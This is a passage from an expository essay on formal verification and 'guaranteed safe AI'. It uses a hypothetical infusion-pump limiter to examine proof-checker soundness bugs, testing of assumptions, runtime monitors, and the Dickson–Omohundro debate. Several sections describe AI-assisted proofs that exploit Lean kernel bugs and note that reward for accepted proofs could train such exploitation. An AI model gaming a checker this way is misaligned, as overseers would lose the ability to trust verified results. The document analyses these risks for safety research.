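With little human guidance, Claude agents wrote a verified Lean version of zlib, a common method of compressing files. A June 2026 presentation from Lean shows a theorem that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. *Who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing the program (running it on many generated inputs) turned up a 156-byte ZIP file that crashed it. The file gave its own compressed size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so the program asked for more memory than the computer had. The ordinary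 unzip program checks the stated size first. The proofs cover compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the code that reads the archive. The fuzzing also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

In the pump, the code that turns the agent's message into a number corresponds to the archive reader. If this code read "1.5 mg" as 15 mg, the limiter would still enforce the hourly limit and Claim A would still be true. But the patient could get ten times the requested dose whenever the limit allowed it, and might be harmed.

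### When the checker is wrong

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean reported no error.

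Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that no sound checker should accept. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of the report. Until users installed the fix, anyone who knew the trick could get Lean to accept a proof of any statement, including that a limiter with no code never exceeds the limit.

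The bug involved inductive types, which are kinds of data that a programmer defines by listing the ways to build them. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. A type can also have a phantom parameter, which its definition names but never uses. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the kernel did not fully handle nested types with phantom parameters, so some expressions bypassed the type checker, which rejects nonsensical steps in a proof. Someone writing an ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger this bug by accident.

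Lean users can run independent checkers as well as the official kernel. One of these, nanoda, did not have the kernel bug, but Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reports that nanoda also accepted the disproof. Kumar's proof exploited a separate bug in nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed. The comparison tool that Lean recommends for proofs that might be deceptive did not protect against the kernel bug either.

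This limits what a second checker can add. If two checkers have unrelated bugs, an honest author's mistake is very unlikely to trigger both and get through. But someone who looks for bugs can find one in each checker and write a proof that uses both, so the chance of a false proof getting through is much higher than the product of the small chances that each checker misses an honest mistake. The same problem arose with an agent that learns to exploit a faulty limiter.

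A second checker still makes deception harder, because a deceptive proof needs an exploit for each one. Lean's presentation lists three independent kernels besides the official one, and a public site lets anyone submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and developers can find it. The notes for a later Lean release describe more kernel bugs that could also affect the comparison tool, unless users ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

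AI systems now help people find such bugs as well as exploit them. On 22 July, Lean's developers had already fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a fault in a function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel, could make Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. De Moura expects more cases like the Collatz one, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

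Rushby estimated in 2009 that errors in the theorem prover contribute only about 10⁻⁵ to the probability of imperfection. That still seems plausible for a proof that a person writes in good faith. It is harder to defend for a proof from an AI system whose training rewards any proof the checker accepts, since such training could also reward exploiting bugs in the checker. The limiter's proof is a few lines long, so an engineer can read it. A hospital that relies on a proof too long to read should use several checkers and repeat the check whenever their developers fix a bug, which takes much less work than writing a new proof.

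### Do proved parts fail less often?

The record supports the claim that proved parts of systems fail less often, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much less. Testing found bugs in the middle end of every other compiler but none in CompCert's verified one, and Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols that others had proved correct. Neither study measured failures per year of use, and the number of bugs that researchers find depends on how hard they look. The 2026 proofs are too recent to have much of a track record.

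The known failures mostly occurred where proved code meets something unproved, such as a network, a disk, a file format or another program. This is partly a matter of logic, as with the 16 bugs. It is also easy to misjudge which parts have been proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" (parts of the software design) of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) wrote in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

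For the pump, this record gives more reason to doubt claims C and D than claim A. All three distributed systems had at least one fault outside their proofs, even though experts in verification built them. They were research prototypes, and a medical manufacturer would presumably test more. Even so, the invented figures of 0.97 for the pump model and 0.96 for command routing look too high unless engineers have tested the boundary directly, by restarting the pump mid-dose, sending the same command twice and feeding the limiter malformed messages.

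## How are the assumptions beneath a proof tested?

Claim C is that the real sensors and pump behave as the limiter's proof assumes. Further proofs about the limiter cannot support this claim, but engineers can test the assumptions before treatment begins and monitor them once it has begun. They can also rewrite the proof so that it assumes less.

### Turning assumptions into predictions

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines an assumption as a statement that could be true but that some observation could show to be false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation would count against it.

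Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about physical systems under software control. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. They concluded that many authors take accurate sensing for granted without saying so. The pump's engineers could avoid this by writing a prediction beside each assumption:

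| Assumption | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate. | When the pump delivers 6 mg into a measuring vessel, the sensor reads between 5.8 and 6.2 mg. |
| The pump delivers the commanded dose. | The vessel receives within 2% of each dose, at every motor speed. |
| The limiter has the correct total for the past hour. | After a restart in the middle of treatment, the record of earlier doses is still there. |
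| Each millilitre contains the labelled amount of drug. | A laboratory finds the labelled strength in syringes that nurses have prepared. |

The assumption about the label does not appear in the proof. It matters because the sensor measures fluid, and the pump uses the label to convert millilitres to milligrams.

Some tests are much more informative than others. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, recommends comparing how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose sensors that stay accurate pass a bench test 99% of the time, and sensors that drift with age pass 97% of the time while they are new. A pass by a new sensor is then almost no evidence against drift. If drifting sensors pass only 20% of the time after three years, a pass by a three-year-old sensor is about five times as likely if the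 sensors stay accurate as if they drift.

Listing the assumptions also lets engineers divide the work between proof and statistics. In his 2010 paper, Rushby described how this works for fault-tolerant systems, which are designed to keep working when some components fail. Such systems often break down because a component fails in a way the designers did not expect. To prove that the system works, the designers must specify which kinds of component failure it tolerates and how many at once. The proof covers every case within those limits, and engineers separately estimate the probability that real failures stay within them.

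For example, the pump could have three flow sensors, with the limiter using the middle reading. If at most one sensor is wrong, the middle reading either comes from an accurate sensor or lies between two accurate readings, so a proof can rely on it. The chance that two sensors are wrong at once has to be measured. If each is wrong in one hour out of 1,000, independently of the others, two or more are wrong in about three hours out of a million. But if all three are the same model and drift in the same way, they could be wrong together far more often.

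A design that tolerates more failures may also need stronger assumptions. Rushby's example is a group of computers that must agree even though some are faulty. They can tolerate more faulty members if they sign their messages, but the method fails if the signatures are flawed.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

To test claim C, engineers could deliver known doses into a vessel and count a trial as a failure if the sensor's error is too large. If the probability of failure on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%:

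(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This gives about 3,000 trials for a failure probability below 10⁻³ and 30,000 for one below 10⁻⁴. At 99% confidence, the numbers rise to about 4,600 and 46,000.

Even 3,000 trials without a failure would only weakly support claim C. If a serious sensor error occurs in 1 treatment out of 1,000, a hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year should expect two such errors a year. The confidence of 0.97 that reviewers gave claim C would require the probability of an error to be about 1 in 66,000 per treatment. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 200,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to include many sensors of different ages, since testing one new sensor 200,000 times would reveal little about the others.

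Aircraft control systems have much stricter targets, such as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same formula, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the average wait for one failure if the failure probability were 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy of the system, and still about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

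Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for flight, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

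The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. It is also doubtful that failures are generally independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

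Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in well-isolated hardware are independent, though they say nobody can prove it. Their view gives some support to the calculation for three flow sensors, unless the sensors share a design flaw. The two-channel bound does not help here either, because it requires a channel that might be perfect, and no physical sensor is.

Test results also stop being valid when conditions change. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the test inputs, not merely a similar one. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The records of past use contain no such combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally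 produces it, the software will keep failing there despite its clean record.

In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The pump's engineers may also be unaware of some conditions their results depend on. For instance, trials with adult doses might not apply to a children's ward, where the doses are so small that the sensor may be less accurate. The hospital would need new trials for that ward, and probably for each new type of sensor.

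### Allowing for error in the model

The original proof assumes that *s* equals *h* exactly, which is false for any real sensor. Engineers can replace this with a weaker assumption, that the reading is never more than *e* milligrams away from the true amount. The limiter then needs a safety margin:

p = min(d, L − s − e)

As before, the limiter passes nothing when L − s − e is zero or less. Since h is at most s + e, the new total h + p is at most (s + e) + (L − s − e) = L. In the earlier example, the patient had received 6 mg, the sensor read 4 mg and the limit was 10 mg. With a margin of 2 mg, the limiter would allow only 4 mg more, bringing the total to 10 mg instead of 12.

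Trials can help engineers choose the margin. If 3,000 trials produce no error above 2 mg, engineers can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A wider margin makes the assumption more likely to be true but the pump less useful. With a margin of 2 mg, a patient can receive at most 8 mg an hour if the sensor is accurate, and only 6 mg if it reads 2 mg too high. Some patients may need more. Raising the limit to 12 mg would restore the higher doses but also allow 12 mg when the sensor reads 2 mg too low.

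The sensor is a favourable case because engineers can measure its error directly. Bounding the errors in a model of society or biology would be far harder.

### Monitoring in operation

Tests before use cannot show that the sensor is working today. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to check during operation whether a system still fits the model in its proof. Their example is a water tank with a controller that chooses the flow in or out at least once every ε seconds. If the water level is *x* and the maximum is *m*, the controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, because ε seconds at that rate would at most fill the tank. They proved that a tank that fits this model never overflows.

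A theorem prover then derives three monitors from the model:

- The model monitor compares the last two measurements. The new level should equal the old level plus *f* times the elapsed time, with some slack for small disturbances, and no more than ε seconds should have passed. A leak or a stuck valve would violate this condition.
- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. If the model does not allow the command, the monitor replaces it with a default that the proof covers.
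- The prediction monitor calculates whether the tank could become unsafe before the next check if it departed from the model by some maximum amount.

If a monitor's condition fails, the system switches to a fallback, such as closing the inlet. Checking only for water above the maximum level would be too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. The prover also proves that each monitor is correct. If the conditions hold, and the real tank never departs from the model by more than the maximum amount, the safety guarantee applies to the running tank.

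The pump's limiter already acts as a controller monitor, since it replaces excessive commands with smaller ones. Engineers could add a model monitor that compares the commands with the sensor's readings. In the example where the sensor read 4 mg after a delivery of 6 mg, this monitor would detect the mismatch between the 6 mg commanded and the 4 mg recorded, and could trigger the fallback before the next dose. The mismatch would not show whether the sensor or the motor was at fault, but either fault would make claim C false.

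A monitor can miss some errors, however. If a nurse loads a syringe with a drug at twice the labelled strength, the commands and the readings will agree while the patient receives a double dose. Small errors can also add up. If the monitor tolerates an error of 0.1 mg per dose, 20 doses in an hour could deliver 2 mg too much, unless the monitor also checks the running total.

A monitor also cannot detect what happens between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit, so they assume a limit. That limit is itself an assumption about the physical system, which engineers have to support with tests.

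The fallback must also be safe. Closing the inlet is safe for the tank, but stopping the pump could dangerously underdose the patient. The hospital might instead choose a low fixed rate and an alarm that calls a nurse, and clinicians would have to show that this rate is safe for each patient.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to systems with uncertain sensors and motors. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, turned verified models, together with their monitors, into verified programs and ran them on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining uncertainty in such a system is whether the physical model matches reality, which the monitors check.

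### Checking aircraft advice against proved conditions

Engineers can also use the conditions from a proof to examine a system's decisions before it enters service. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend, or limit how fast they do either. It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advice comes mainly from a table of scores, which was too large to verify directly.

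Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out when each piece of advice would be safe, without looking at the table. They assumed that the pilot starts to comply within a set delay, typically five seconds, and then accelerates up or down at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Otherwise the pilot may fly in any way that fits the advice, so the proof covers infinitely many paths. But the model assumes that, seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed, and that the other aircraft never changes its rate of climb or descent. For each piece of advice, the team identified a set of positions and speeds from which following it prevents a near collision, and proved this with a theorem prover.

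The team then compared the table's advice with these conditions at 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice, which took a cluster of computers about eight days. A combination counted as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proved condition but some other advice would have met it. They first checked the roughly 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force, and found about 15 billion counterexamples. Many of these were not real dangers, because ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots too early and can strengthen its advice later. After proving new conditions that allow for a later correction, the team found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples in the full comparison, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

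In one case from the first comparison, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 20 seconds apart. If neither pilot changes anything, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once and ACAS X does not correct the advice, the two aircraft nearly collide. The developers of ACAS X had independently found the same problem through simulation and were already fixing it, so testing could find this fault without a proof. The proved conditions had the advantage of letting the team check every entry in the table.

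The comparison was limited because it assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were and checked only the points in the table, although ACAS X also calculates advice for situations between those points. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Pilots might also not follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an earlier collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

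### When a component has learned its behaviour

Suppose the hospital replaces the flow sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates from the image how much fluid has left the syringe. Engineers can no longer obtain a maximum error from the manufacturer, and the network's accuracy may depend on lighting, reflections or the colour of the drug. Li and colleagues found that authors rarely state assumptions about neural networks, even though such networks are now common in these systems.

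Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to verify such a system and then measure whether the result still applies elsewhere. For the pump, the method would work as follows:

1. For each true fluid level, engineers count how often the network gives each estimate, and put a confidence interval around each frequency.
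2. A program calculates the lowest probability of safe operation for any frequencies within those intervals. Suppose this is 99%.
3. The hospital collects new images in another ward and calculates the probability that the frequencies there also lie within the original intervals. Suppose this is 90%.

The engineers could then be 90% confident that the pump in the new ward has at least a 99% chance of operating safely. Keeping the two numbers separate lets the engineers see whether the doubt is about the pump's safety under the model or about whether the model fits the new ward. Peper and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley while a network estimates its position from images. The method reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones.

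The third step produces a separate probability for each state, such as each fluid level, and Peper and colleagues summarise these by their median because a few states with little data would otherwise make the result misleadingly low. But if glare makes the network misread nearly empty syringes, the median could stay high because the model fits most other levels well. Their theorem for new surroundings applies to their most conservative version rather than the median, so a hospital that used the median should also check the dangerous levels separately.

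For some learned systems, it is hard to write down what a monitor should check. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as an open problem, because a system that works directly from images may have no simple variable like *h*. The paper proposes monitoring the network's internal representations instead, but acknowledges that two situations can have similar representations even when the difference between them matters. For example, a syringe with an air bubble might have almost the same representation as one without.

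Large AI models could help by drafting monitoring rules from written requirements and failed verification attempts, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests. Someone would still have to check that the rules mean what the engineers intended, as with any AI-written specification.

Even a learned model that predicts well may not support a safety claim. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that predicting what usually happens differs from predicting what would happen if someone changed the conditions. Suppose technicians replace the pump's camera every year, so the hospital's records contain only cameras with clear lenses. A model trained on those records might predict the network's errors accurately, but it would give the hospital no reason to think that cameras could safely stay in use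 for three years.

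## Could a model of the world be good enough for proofs about advanced AI?

The proof about the water tank needs a model with one variable, the water level. Proofs about an AI system that acts in a hospital, a laboratory or the wider economy would need a far larger world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that a proof takes as given. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build one accurate enough.

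In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people can, so that it provably meets requirements people have specified. They expected advanced AI to make the necessary proofs feasible soon, and described this approach as the only path that guarantees control. Testers can overlook a weakness that a powerful AI system, or a person misusing one, may later find, but no system, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible.

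*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by a larger group a year later, broadened the proposal into a family of methods with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can check the whole AI system or only an output, such as a plan or a program. If it checks only the output, nobody has to prove anything about the inside of a neural network.

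### What the certificate would assert

A certificate for the infusion pump might establish that the chance of a harmful overdose in any hour of treatment is below one in a million. It would establish this only if the world model is accurate, just as the limiter's proof establishes h + p ≤ L only if the sensor is accurate. But the world model would have to describe patients as well as a sensor and a motor. The claim that real patients fit this description is a linking premise, which the verifier does not check.

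Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Possible example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | An agent trained on records of past treatments |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts how patients react |
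| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | AI-written models of how the body clears the drug, compared with published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same models after pharmacologists have checked every equation |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A model of drug clearance derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The limiter never passes more than the agent requests" |

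The statement in the last row is true for any patient and any sensor, so the hospital can't learn from it whether a patient is safe. A claim about harm requires some model of the person who might be harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues would let one system mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

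In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, which biology and society lack. In 2022, researchers simulated one of the simplest possible cells, with about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. But a human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to show its full effects. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, developers would also need a model of whoever eventually reads it.

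Omohundro replied that physics does have complete rules for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Physicists have tested these theories up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have precise models of beams, fluids and circuits, based on both physics and experiment.

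He added that a proof does not require a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² is at most *E*, and *x* never exceeds √(2E/k). This limit holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the motion.

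Dickson next objects that even perfect rules are useless without data about the starting point. Predicting a drug's effect on a patient with a physical model requires very detailed data on the patient's current state. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers can't get from physics alone, so they would have to infer them from observations and allow for uncertainty. Omohundro answered that if nobody can tell whether a system is safe, its makers should not expose people to it.

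Dickson also pointed out that existing proofs cover little. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for software faults and did not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cited an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk. The proofs about aircraft advice cover more because they concern the motion of real aircraft, but they assume that both aircraft fly in straight lines and that pilots follow the advice.

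Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Dickson had criticised the idea of proving that a DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order, cannot produce anything harmful. Omohundro said he meant something simpler, a machine that would make only sequences digitally signed by an approved body and would erase its cryptographic keys if anybody tampered with it. The proof would be about signatures and hardware, and a committee of experts would still decide which sequences are safe. The work is divided the same way for the pump, where the limiter enforces a number that clinicians have to choose.

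His other example was bridges. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Omohundro proposed writing engineers' design rules in a language such as Lean, so that anyone could check whether a design follows them. Another participant in the discussion objected that these rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand. An AI system designing a bridge to fail could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand such an attacker, and concluded that engineers need proofs covering everything an attacker could do. Those proofs would need a more detailed world model than engineers use now, so Dickson's first objection applies again.

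### Does known physics give a usable model?

Knowing the complete laws of physics does not make a calculation feasible. One critic of Omohundro argued that somebody who knew only quantum theory, and had never seen ice, could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Scientists instead build separate theories of fluids, crystals and cells, and fit each to measurements. A defender of the physics replied that an unlimited computer would get the right freezing point from the known laws. Both could be right, but a hospital would have to do its calculations on a computer with limited power.

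Physics can still provide useful limits. If a syringe holds 50 mg of a drug, the pump can't deliver more than 50 mg from it, whatever the agent, the sensor or the software does. The argument about the spring works the same way. But whether 50 mg would kill a particular patient depends on body weight, kidney function and other drugs, whose effects clinicians know from trials and experience. No law of physics limits how often a tired nurse loads the wrong syringe, either. Physics therefore helps with claims A and C, about the limiter and the equipment, but does little for B and E, about safe limits and other hazards.

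Omohundro also used Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it must exist. The theorem applies to statements that follow from a given set of axioms. Applying it to a hospital requires axioms that describe the hospital, and the dispute is about whether anyone can write them.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on generated inputs. He turned down an offer to co-author the paper on guaranteed safe AI, although he supports the research as one approach among several. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that after proving something relative to a world model, developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't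 happen. Elsewhere he asked advocates, as an exercise, to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block dangerous outcomes without also blocking valuable research.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Making them explicit is useful, but it does not justify the word "guarantee". A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 trials also relies on assumptions, and does not usually call the result a guarantee.

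They also argue that an AI system capable of taking control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because a plan needs to work along only one path and the AI system can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take.

Their most practical reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then be safe in reality with probability at least

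(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the pump's model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, this bound is only about 42% for a pump that runs all year (8,760 hours). For the bound to reach 99%, the model could be wrong in no more than about one hour out of 870,000. By the rule for trials without a failure, showing that would take about 2.6 million hours of testing. The true probability of safety could be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the guarantee weakens quickly over a long period.

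A model can also cover a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting behaviour accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the system against all of them. For the pump, the set could include a nurse pressing the buttons in any order. A larger set is more likely to include what nurses really do, but fewer systems will pass, and no useful pump can pass if the set includes loading any drug at any strength.

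For situations outside the model, they would add run-time monitors and a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety requirements. These safeguards can make up for an inaccurate model if some action is safe in every situation. A DNA synthesizer, for instance, can refuse to make a sequence. The pump has no such action because stopping it can also cause harm, and the same is true of controllers for power grids and aircraft.

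### A bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors of the proposal, and other colleagues published a bound in 2024 that puts a number on this kind of caution. The AI system keeps many theories of how the world works, and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the data. Before each action, it looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. In words, the probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any plausible theory gives:

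P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

If the right-hand side is too high, the system rejects the action.

Suppose there are two theories about a patient: the kidneys are healthy, and a dose has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, or they are failing, and the chance is 30%. If the data give the first theory a weight of 99%, the average chance of harm is about 0.3%, and a system that used the average might allow the dose. A system that used the cautious bound of 30% would wait for a blood test.

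A theory has to become very implausible before the system can safely ignore it. The true theory, meaning the one that generates the data, has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting weight. So if it started at 1%, a system that kept every theory with a weight of at least 0.05% would have at least a 95% chance of never discarding it.

This assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. If every theory assumes the syringe's label is correct, none predicts the harm from a double-strength syringe, and the bound can be low even though the danger is high. Any theory of a hospital that people or machines can write down is probably false in some details, so in practice the system would have to rely on a theory that is close enough to the truth, and the bound does not define how close that is. Adding theories makes it more likely that one is right,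 but also that some odd theory predicts disaster from every action, in which case the system would do nothing.

Calculation is another obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact weights are usually impossible to compute, so a neural network would have to estimate them. They expect the estimates to improve with more computing power, but until then, errors in the network add to the doubt about the theories.

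### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, whose first director was Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

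The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million meant for the team went to software tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme then dropped its second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, because AI progress had disproved one of its hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

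ARIA therefore changed course for reasons other than a failure of world models. But the programme has moved from physical systems, where Dickson's objections are strongest, to software and hardware, where they are much weaker because the world model for a piece of software mostly describes a processor and what attackers can do. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Its earlier projects on physical systems can run to completion. For one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for the industry, so a guarantee about a working supply chain is still some way off.

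In her plan for the rest of the programme, which ends in 2027, Ammann accepts part of the critics' case. As AI does more of the proving, she expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Dickson asked how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them, and Ammann treats this problem as unsolved too. For models of climate or epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

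The advocates were right about how quickly proofs would become easier to produce. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems in about two years. In November 2025, Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could write verified code for 82% of test problems in the language Dafny, though only 27% in Lean. A year later, Google DeepMind's agents had written millions of lines of Lean proof about Signal's core library. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but he doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the physical world. The work at ARIA has not yet tested whether he was right.

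One project Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called this a compact test of the whole approach and publicly offered to bet against it. The proof would need a model of metal parts and a definition of picking. That definition is hard to write because it would have to settle, for example, whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth counts as a pick. Omohundro suggested making the proof easier by physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker can't learn anything about the right key by probing the lock.

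Omohundro declined to bet, but a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working locks by the end of 2026. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, with full access to the design. The co-author breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning. The co-author later put the chance below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede because it was unclear how much AI alone might speed up the work. In early December 2026, the first deadline was a few weeks away.

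## Do theorems about agents and programs support claims about AI risk?

A proof about the pump's limiter concerns one system, and a proof about the whole hospital would need a detailed world model. Other theorems are far more general, covering every agent that maximizes reward or every possible computer program. People cite them as evidence that advanced AI will be dangerous or that engineers can make it safe. Each of these arguments needs a premise linking the mathematics to real AI systems.

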